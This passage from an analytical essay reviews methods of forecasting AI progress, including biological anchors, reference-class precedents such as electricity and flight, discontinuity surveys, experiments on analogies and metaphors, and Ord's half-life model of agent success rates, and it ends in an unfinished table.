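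In games, AI has mostly taken decades to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs reached the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, then took 49 years to cross the human range. Draughts programs took about 38 years. Go programs took more than 30 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Programs for StarCraft, a computer strategy game, took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). Progress was faster in sorting photographs by what they show, where AI Impacts (2020) puts the time from untrained to trained human performance at three years.

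Four of the five crossings were slow, which counts against the forecast, but less than it seems to. People invented these games and kept playing them partly because they separate good players from weak ones, so a wide human range isn't surprising. The dates are also uncertain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers sometimes tested programs only against experts, which makes it hard to tell when AI passed an ordinary person. All five records also end by 2020, before general-purpose language models were widely used.

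Yudkowsky's line could still be right about brains. Einstein and the village idiot might well be close together if we measured how much a mind's design has to change to get from one to the other. But a forecaster needs to know how much work it takes to turn a mediocre AI into an excellent one, and in chess that step took most of the work.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet attempt

In late 2024 the essay *AI is Racing Forward* described progress as fast travel "on a Very Long Road". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently said that extrapolating the trend pointed to human-level AI by 2026 or 2027. The essay agreed that progress was fast but disputed that human-level AI was so close, comparing AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific.

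It argues that people judge AI on tasks it is ready to attempt, such as passing the bar exam, and forget the ones it can't start, such as managing a room of eight-year-olds. It imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming. The robot seems about to sweep the Games only if we overlook that it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate.

This is a good reason to distrust a high average score, but it doesn't measure the distance. Nobody knows how many hard problems lie between today's AI and a competent teacher, whereas the width of the Pacific is known. One reader also objected that several of the essay's examples depend more on access than on intelligence. An AI can't reminisce with your old friend because it hasn't seen your messages, and you could give it access to them in an afternoon.

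In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) starts from the same blind spot and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Erdil argues that forecasters who look only at present abilities will underestimate AI because they leave out everything it will learn to do from scratch. For example, a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do, but left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions. Erdil's most detailed example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by only about 0.7% in ten years. Erdil thinks this figure would suit better versions of existing language models, but not systems that can do entirely new kinds of work. He also mentions Hanson's extrapolation as an earlier use of the same method. At Hanson's rate, AI would have covered only another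 3.5 to 7% of the distance from 2012 to 2026, which is hard to reconcile with systems that now finish a week of software work.

Erdil still trusts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do passably. For other tasks, he recommends estimating how hard the task is in itself, using the human brain as proof that it is possible. In one calculation, he estimates how much computing it would take to discover learning algorithms as good as the brain's. Evolution sets an upper bound of about 10^45 operations, and developers had used at most around 10^30, a gap of fifteen tenfold steps. Using a thousand times as much by 2030 would cover three of those steps, so he puts the chance of discovering such algorithms by then at about 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but adds that developers' ability to make up for worse algorithms with more computing should raise it again.

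The 20% also depends on a choice of scale. Erdil treats each tenfold step as equally likely to be the one that succeeds, which is reasonable when we don't know even the rough size of the answer. If each individual operation were equally likely instead, the same figures would give a chance of about one in a trillion.

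## Brains, aeroplanes and industrial revolutions: forecasting from precedents

Erdil's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's learning relies on a precedent, because evolution has produced that learning once. To get a number from a precedent, forecasters choose a reference class, look at how fast its cases progressed or how long they took, and adjust for how the new case differs.

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but American factories got large productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s, about 40 years later. If AI follows the same schedule, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the gains will arrive around 2062. If software spreads twice as fast as motors did, they will arrive around 2042. Counting from deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 changes those dates to 2052 and 2032. Forecasts based on this one precedent can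 therefore differ by 30 years, depending on the start date and speed of adoption the forecaster chooses.

### From the brain to a date

The human brain is the most popular precedent for estimating how much computing power AI needs. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recounts two early attempts. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers were on course to reach that speed. Supercomputers reached it in time, but nobody had built strong AI by then. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. His estimate is 2,000 times Moravec's, a difference of about eleven doublings of computer power.

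Both men estimated what it takes to run a brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked what it would take to train a model to do comparable work. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. Her main method has four steps:

1. A brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Cotra assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second.
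2. The neural networks of 2020 had a fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At that ratio, the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses.
3. Models with more parameters need more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8.
4. Each example has an "effective horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word and years for long-term planning.

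The training requirement is the operations per subjective second, times the seconds per example, times the number of examples. With 10^14 examples of about eight hours each, which roughly reproduces her middle estimate, it comes to

10^16 × (3 × 10^4) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 operations

The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty, so she used three ranges for it. She added three other ways of counting, which she called anchors. The table lists her weights and central estimates from a summary by Epoch AI.

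| Anchor | What it assumes or counts | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples lasting from a second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples lasting from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples lasting from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
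| Evolution | All computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor computed about as much as a tiny worm. She multiplied 10^21 such animals by 10^4 operations per second and 10^16 seconds.

To get a date, Cotra forecast when a developer could afford this much computing. Epoch AI reports that she expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

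### Which number was wrong

By early 2026, a median in the 2050s looked far too late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Alexander takes these figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing.

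The next table shows why one growth rate matters so much. It gives the time needed to increase effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a factor of ten billion.

| Growth rates | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.5-fold | 26 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms improving threefold a year | 5.6-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI's measurements and projections | 10.7-fold | 10 |

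Cotra had little evidence on how fast algorithms improve. Her main source found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She used a lower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Alexander thinks matching AlexNet was a poor guide because the task was easy and researchers had already found most of the big savings. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

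When Crox put the newer figures into the later model, it forecast AGI in 2030. But the correction is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of a roughly three- to fourfold gain a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. That paper measures how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls, and includes improvements made after the initial training. If 16-fold were the right figure for Cotra's model, the 26 years in the table would shrink to seven.

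### Does the brain tell us anything?

Yudkowsky had attacked the method itself in 2021, before anyone knew which parameter was wrong. He argued that the arrival date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but not the other two. A brain shows how much computing evolution needed with its own methods, which is a different quantity from how much people would need with theirs.

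Yudkowsky supported this with a comparison to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction is obviously absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we miss the absurdity of forecasting from computation only because we understand less about how they use it.

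Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's work, answered the critique in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said most of it was aimed at assumptions her report explicitly did not make about how developers would build transformative AI. Cotra's model did include a term for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky argued that new knowledge does more than make old methods more efficient. If algorithms had simply doubled in efficiency every two to three years, someone with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power could have matched any AI of 2021, which he found implausible.

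*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* takes Yudkowsky's side and objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging cancels out errors when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but it doesn't help when the estimates have nothing to do with the answer. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors balance out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon brain anchor barely changes the forecast. The critic considers reasoning models the sort of new method that Yudkowsky said would upset the forecast, while Alexander thinks their effect is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

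Some of the adjustments also had weak support. In a comment reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that Cotra estimated how far AI lagged behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they provide little evidence about AI in 2020.

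Cotra's forecast got a growth rate wrong, but its brain figures remain untested because people still dispute whether any model is transformative. Those figures also matter less than they used to. The short- and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, a gap that takes 13 years to close at Cotra's growth rates but only five at Epoch AI's. Later forecasters have kept the computing framework and replaced the brain figures. Lifland and colleagues explain that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to set how much effective computing an automated coder needs.

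### Birds, aeroplanes and living cells

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, much as brains show that general intelligence is, but birds gave no indication of when people would fly. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Yudkowsky uses flight and nuclear weapons as examples of inventions that people correctly expected but could not date, even two years ahead.

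A forum essay from 2026 takes as its precedent the unfinished attempt to build a living cell from scratch. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a living bacterium with a genome assembled from manufactured DNA, but the researchers had copied the genes from nature and couldn't have designed such a cell themselves. The essay suggests that AI models may be similar, in that they can really write programs even though their makers don't understand how to design a mind. On this view, a string of impressive results is weak evidence of how much remains to be invented, and the essay concludes that true synthetic life could take one year, twenty, fifty or more.

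This is a good warning about the word "nearly", but it matters mainly if developers have to understand intelligence to produce it. A copied genome still makes a living cell, and an employer won't care whether anyone could have designed a useful model by hand. The analogy is stronger as an argument that AI will struggle with work that has no human examples to learn from. The mathematical problems AI has recently solved are evidence against that, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. The essay acknowledges that there is no reason to expect any analogy for AGI to be deeply correct.

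### Why electricity took forty years

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for forecasting AI's effects from a slow precedent in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, useful applications, and adoption. Adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, so they expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades.

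Electricity shows how this works. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The large gains came when they put a separate motor on each machine, since they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings, new wiring and managers who had learned to organise production differently.

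*AI 2027* describes a very different sequence, in which AI first speeds up AI research and then transforms the rest of the economy. The two views differ on several things that people can observe.

| What to observe | If AI spreads as electricity did | If *AI 2027* is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | Rises modestly, held back by experiments and people | Rises many times over as AI takes over the research |
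| Test results and real jobs | Test scores stay well ahead of useful work | The gap closes quickly |
| Adoption outside software | Takes years or decades | Takes months once AI is superhuman |
| Economic growth | Stays near its usual rate into the 2030s | Surges soon after AI takes over research |

Events in 2026 favour *AI 2027* on the first row. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is uncertain, but it is hard to reconcile with a modest effect. The second row looks better for Narayanan and Kapoor. Models did much worse on real work than on benchmarks in both Hong's test and Naam's estimates. Robotaxis also fit the slow precedent, taking more than a decade to go from convincing demonstrations to wide public service. It is too early to judge economic growth.

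These results are compatible, because the electricity precedent is about how quickly customers adopt a technology. In *AI 2027* the crucial adopter is the AI company itself, which already has the computers and needs no new factory to let AI write its code. Slow adoption by hospitals and builders is therefore weak evidence against a feedback loop inside the company, and fast progress there is weak evidence that hospitals will reorganise quickly.

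### How often technology jumps

Nuclear weapons are a precedent for a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for others to find out how often to expect one. It calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record came. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 would be 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity. The investigation called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

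The researchers examined 38 trends for sudden jumps, which they measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and twelve had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons were worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per unit of weight, but the researchers found no clear gain in energy per dollar. The best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

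AI Impacts found discontinuities in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. That rate is too high for technology in general because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of a different list of 50 technologies. It guesses that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which is 8% of the list.

Forecasting AI progress from these counts requires choosing between a rate per year and a rate per new record. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which gives about a 1% chance of a jump over ten years. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If AI sets twenty new records on some measure in those ten years, the chance is about 25%. The two estimates differ so much because AI sets records far more often than bridges or ships do.

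A jump of a given number of years is also larger when the trend is fast. METR's time horizon has doubled every 196 days over the long run, so even a ten-year jump would multiply it about 400,000 times, taking a horizon of one hour to roughly 200 years of full-time work. A two-year jump would multiply it about 13 times, which would be a surprise but too small for the survey to count. The survey is therefore decent evidence against a jump as extreme as the atomic bomb's, but little evidence about smaller jumps that could still upset a forecast.

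The number of jumps depends on the assumed growth curve. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships and their successors jumped more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend eleven times if the researchers treated that trend as linear or exponential, but never if they treated it as hyperbolic.

### Choosing the class

The idea of forecasting from a reference class owes much to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He once helped write a school curriculum, which his team expected to finish in about two years. A colleague then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. His team took eight years. Kahneman called the team's own reasoning the inside view and the record of similar projects the outside view.

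It was fairly clear which curriculum projects were similar, but people on opposite sides of the AI debate can each find a class of precedents that supports them. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog they shared. Hanson's class was the great changes in economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The first change sped up growth about 255-fold and the second 60-fold. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He expected the gains to be spread across the whole economy, as they were after the earlier changes.

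Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes, and his main precedent was human evolution. A modest change to an ape's brain produced a species that took over the planet, so he thought a single AI project might pull far ahead of everyone else. He doubted that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were much of a guide here, because human brains stayed the same through both, while an AI could redesign its own.

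Since then, several companies have stayed close together at the front of AI, as Hanson's reference class suggests. But the same general methods have worked across many fields with little tailoring, as Yudkowsky expected, and he writes that systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 exceeded even what he had pictured when he argued with Hanson.

Calling one's preferred reference class "the outside view" can make anyone who disagrees look arrogant. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, urged forecasters to stop using the phrase. People had come to use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and drawing a single analogy. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't automatically apply to any of these. He recommended naming the method used, so that others can ask whether it works.

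The most important question about a reference class is what caused the past rate and whether that cause is present in the new case. Yudkowsky likewise says that two things must be sufficiently similar before a forecaster can use one as a base rate for the other. Electricity is a suitable precedent for factories that must rebuild before they can use AI, but not for software firms. A forecaster can therefore use different reference classes for different parts of the economy.

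Causes won't always settle which class to use, because people disagree about causes too. A forecaster torn between two classes can give both dates, with a weight for each, instead of averaging them. If electricity points to 2062 and the forecaster's fast precedent points to 2030, the average is 2046, which neither precedent supports.

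## What experiments show about forecasting by analogy and metaphor

People who forecast from a precedent may stop at the first one that seems to fit. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on a single precedent, the British oil port of Milford Haven. Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether experts predict better when they have to search for precedents methodically.

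### Listing cases before forecasting

In their method, an administrator describes the situation and lists its possible outcomes. Each expert names as many similar cases as they can, rates the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and notes which listed outcome is closest to what happened in that case. The administrator then follows a fixed rule and forecasts the outcome matched to the case the expert rated most similar. For example, one expert considering a hostile bid for a telephone company recalled a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the outcome "succeeds at about the price offered", so that became the forecast.

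The experts predicted the outcomes of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and two countries' quarrel over a dam. Experts' unaided judgment was right 32% of the time and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 28% for random guessing.

Structured analogies may have improved accuracy less than those figures suggest, because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Some of the experts they asked for analogies could not think of any, and the researchers counted these experts' 44 forecasts as unaided. Moving them back would lower the accuracy of structured analogies to about 42%. In two of the eight conflicts, including the dam dispute, these experts made up the whole unaided group. The dam dispute had the largest improvement, from 50% to 92%, but that comparison is between experts who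 could think of a similar case and experts who could not.

Forecasts from experts who recalled two or more cases were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for experts who recalled one. These forecasts used only each expert's most similar case, except to break ties, so the difference doesn't show that combining cases helps. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the cases, accuracy was only 39 or 40%. Recalling more cases may give experts a better one to choose from, or the experts who recall more may just know more.

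The results are more encouraging about the fixed rule. After listing their cases, the experts also made their own predictions, 22 of which contradicted their analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45%.

A later test found a smaller benefit. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government schemes, such as the share of eligible students who would buy a subsidised laptop. Experts who listed analogies before making their own forecasts were 8.4% more accurate than unaided experts. The improvement was 27% for the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. It was 54.4% for a group of five experts who recalled analogies and then discussed them face to face.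 There was only one such group, so that result could easily be luck, and collaboration had not helped in Green and Armstrong's study.

Both studies were about how people respond to a dispute or a policy. The most similar questions about AI are also about decisions, such as whether a government will restrict training or a company will delay a release. Even for these, role-playing simulations may work better than analogies. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis on the same problem, reports that simulations were right 62% of the time, against 45% for structured analogies. None of this evidence shows how well analogies predict the speed of technical progress.

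### New products and old ones

Sales of new products are closer to the question of how fast AI will spread. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, used the American sales of 23 older products, such as fax machines and videocassette players, to forecast those of 21 newer ones, such as DVD players and smartphones. They used the Bass model, a standard account of how a product spreads:

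dY/dt = (p + qY/m)(m − Y)

Here Y is the number of people who have bought the product so far and m is the number who eventually will. The constant p measures how readily people buy without others' influence, and q measures how strongly earlier buyers influence the rest. If p is zero, this is the logistic S-curve from the section on plateaus, with m as the ceiling.

A product that hasn't gone on sale has no data for estimating p and q, so the researchers used values from older products. They measured the average error in each year's forecast as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

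| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known afterwards | 14% |
| The best of the 23 older products, chosen afterwards | 30% |
| One older product, chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 | 53% |

The list usually contained a product that would have given a much better forecast, but the researchers couldn't identify it in advance. The closest match on 13 characteristics, including price, portability and whether people used the product for entertainment, was not statistically significantly better than a random choice. Averaging several products helped, but adding more than five or six made little further difference.

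Averaging reduces errors that differ from case to case, but it can't remove an error that all the cases share. Goodwin and colleagues found that q had risen over time, so newer products spread from buyer to buyer faster. Falling prices or online word of mouth may explain this. The older products all predated the change, so forecasts based on them tended to put q too low. A forecaster who averages how fast electricity, cars and personal computers spread could likewise underestimate AI's speed if something new makes it spread faster. If AI instead faces an obstacle that none of them had, the average will overestimate its speed.

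Even an error of 53% understates how inaccurate the method would be in practice, because the researchers took m, the size of the eventual market, from sales figures that nobody would have had at launch. Doing the same for AI would require knowing where progress will level off before fitting the S-curve.

### A market that climbs

A metaphor can also suggest a forecast without naming a precedent. "The Nasdaq climbed higher" describes a share index as if it were a person or animal with a goal, while "the Nasdaq was pushed higher" describes it as an object that an outside force has moved. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) called the first wording an agent metaphor and suspected that it leads people to expect a trend to continue.

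Students saw six days of Nasdaq prices, three rising and three falling, each with a sentence of commentary. The commentary used agent metaphors for some students, object metaphors for others and plain descriptions for the rest. Half the conditions presented the prices as a chart and half as a table of numbers. The students then predicted the next day's closing level on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher).

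When students saw a chart and agent metaphors, their predictions were 1.51 points higher after rising days than after falling days. The gap was 0.55 with object metaphors and 0.42 with plain descriptions. With a table instead of a chart, the wording made no significant difference. The article reports 64 students, but its statistics imply about 108.

Morris and colleagues think the metaphor changed how students saw the line on the chart. A simpler explanation is that students took "climbed" as a hint that the commentator expected further gains. Their own predictions followed what they thought the commentator believed, and the wording had no significant effect after controlling for this. The researchers reply that a hint should work as well beside a table as beside a chart. That is reasonable, but for the students' own predictions, the difference between the chart and table results was not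 statistically reliable.

Charts of AI progress also show rising lines, and people often write that AI is "racing ahead", so the effect may well carry over to AI forecasts. It would not necessarily make them worse. The students were wrong to expect the trend to continue because one day's movement in the stock market barely predicts the next day's. But several trends in AI have lasted for years, and a reader who expects them to continue for another few months will often be right.

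Trends also influence which metaphors people use. Morris and colleagues analysed 1,454 descriptions of stock indexes on an American business programme and found that agent metaphors made up a larger proportion of the commentary when prices rose. If commentators describe AI in the same way, their talk of a race is partly a reaction to past progress and adds little evidence about future progress.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

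The best-known experiments on metaphor and reasoning are about crime, and their results are less settled than summaries often suggest. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city, describing crime as a "beast" to some readers and a "virus" to others. Readers generally favoured enforcement, such as more police patrols, over social reform, but those who read "beast" favoured it more. The effect appeared even when the two reports differed by only that word.

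Few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the metaphor affected people just as much when they couldn't remember it. The effect was fairly small, equivalent to a difference of about 15 percentage points if opinion were evenly split.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and found no effect of calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" on the measures people preferred. They also tested a version of the report that called crime a "problem". In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, 53% of those who read "beast" ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem". Two of the experiments also asked for people's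 views before they read the report, and in both, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word the report used.

The dispute then shifted to how to classify neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five measures people could choose. The researchers had all counted these as enforcement. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) asked a new group to rate the measures on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Neighbourhood watch scored 37, down from 59 in 2011. When they counted it as reform, they found the metaphor effect both in a new experiment with 526 people and in the data from the largest of the four experiments that had failed to find it.

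Changing how answers are counted after a failed replication makes it much easier for researchers to find what they hoped for, though here they had separate ratings to justify it. Their second new experiment is more convincing because it avoided this problem by offering 521 people only two options, street patrols and school programmes. The metaphor again made a difference. Christmann and Göhring also reported in 2016 that they had replicated the main effect of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 study in German. A small effect probably exists, but it can disappear when the meaning of one answer changes.

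Readers in all these experiments gave their opinions on what a city should do about crime. Policy preferences can't be checked against a correct answer, so the experiments can't show whether a metaphor makes judgments less accurate. The readers also knew nothing about Addison beyond one paragraph. Someone who has followed AI for years knows much more about the subject, so a single word might affect them less.

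### Underestimating exponential growth

People can misjudge a curve even without a metaphor. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers and graphs that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential-growth bias.

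Suppose an AI time horizon rises from half a week to a week in 3.6 months. If it keeps doubling at that rate, in three years it will reach 1,024 weeks, or about 20 years of work. Someone who extends the same trend by adding half a week every 3.6 months will expect six weeks, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 170.

In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues studied the bias in a situation people cared about, the coronavirus pandemic. They found that Americans tended to think of the virus's spread as linear. Unlike Wagenaar and Sagaria, they found that telling people to avoid this mistake raised their estimates.

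Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele tested different ways of describing an epidemic the same year. Most of their participants drastically underestimated how many infections slowing its spread could prevent. Stating growth as a doubling time instead of a percentage reduced the bias, which makes sense because the arithmetic is easier. Growth of 26% a day means a doubling every three days, so a reader working out a month's growth can either compound the percentage 30 times or double ten times. When the researchers asked how much time slowing the epidemic would gain, instead of how many cases it would prevent, the median answer was correct.

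This is a good reason to describe AI trends by their doubling times, as METR does, and to ask when a system will reach a given level instead of what level it will reach by a given date. But a doubling time only helps people extend an exponential curve, not judge whether the curve will stay exponential. If growth slows, someone who habitually underestimates it will seem to have forecast well. The bias also doesn't explain every forecast that was too low. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the time horizon was too low even though it assumed exponential growth.

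### Every task or every job

The strongest evidence that wording affects forecasts of AI comes from a survey of AI researchers. In the 2023 edition, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They randomly assigned respondents to be asked either when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, or when machines could do the same for every occupation. The median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

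Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the 69-year gap. The gap was also larger than the change in either median between the 2022 and 2023 editions, which came before and after the release of ChatGPT. The median moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

The experiment compared two sets of questions that differed in more than the word "occupation". Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered several particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates later. Also, only the questions about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. We therefore can't tell from the survey how much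 of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the questions around it.

This effect came from how the survey framed its questions, which involved no metaphor. Cheng and colleagues studied metaphors for AI, but not expectations about its progress. None of the experiments described here tested whether a metaphor changes a forecast about AI.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show the same chart of time horizons to several groups, chosen at random, and describe it to one as a race, to another as a climb towards a plateau and to a third in plain words. Everyone would then estimate when the horizon will reach one month. The plain version matters because, as in the crime experiments, reading about the subject may alone change people's answers. If the groups' median dates differed by only a few months, forecasters would gain much more from defining the event precisely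 than from choosing their metaphors carefully.

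## Turning a comparison into a model that can fail

Forecasters often can't tell in advance which precedent will be a good guide. Philosophers of science have worked on the related question of when a likeness between two things gives us reason to expect another.

### When a likeness is a reason

In the 1960s the British philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, using the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive part is what the two share, such as moving and colliding. The negative part is where they differ, such as colour, which molecules don't have. The neutral part consists of features that nobody has checked yet, which are the source of new predictions. In "AI is hitting a wall", the neutral part is whether progress will stop suddenly and completely.

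Paul Bartha (2010) asks that an analogy state how the features two things share are linked to the feature we want to predict. The link must hold in the familiar case, and nothing we know should prevent it from holding in the new one. A wall stops a car because it is rigid and the car can't go round it, so anyone who predicts that AI will hit a wall when data runs short has to explain why the shortage can't be relieved or worked around.

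John Norton doubts that any general form makes an analogy sound, and thinks that its soundness depends on particular facts. Galileo saw dark patches on the Moon that changed with the angle of the sun, and inferred that it had mountains. The inference was good because the patches were shadows, formed the same way as the shadows of mountains on Earth. For the metaphor of AI hitting a wall, the relevant fact would be something like how much less a model gains from each extra batch of data.

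### Agents that decay like atoms

A radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has lasted. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that AI agents fail on long tasks in much the same way. He measured the length of a task by how long a person would need to do it, as METR does for its time horizons.

He treats a task as a chain of subtasks. If the agent has to get every subtask right, and each minute's worth of work carries the same independent risk of failure, its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

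Let λ be the failure rate per minute. The chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where h = ln 2/λ is the half-life. The agent succeeds half the time when t equals h, so the half-life is also the 50% time horizon. To find the horizon for another success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

For 80%, this gives 0.223/0.693, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For 99%, it gives 0.01005/0.693, so the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. We can check the first figure without logarithms. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches has a 0.8³ = 51% chance of completing all three, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

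These ratios contain no adjustable constants. They should be the same for every agent, however good it is, which makes them easy to test.

### Checking the ratio

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. The table adds METR's estimates for later models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a half-life | Actual ratio |
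|---|---|---|---|---|
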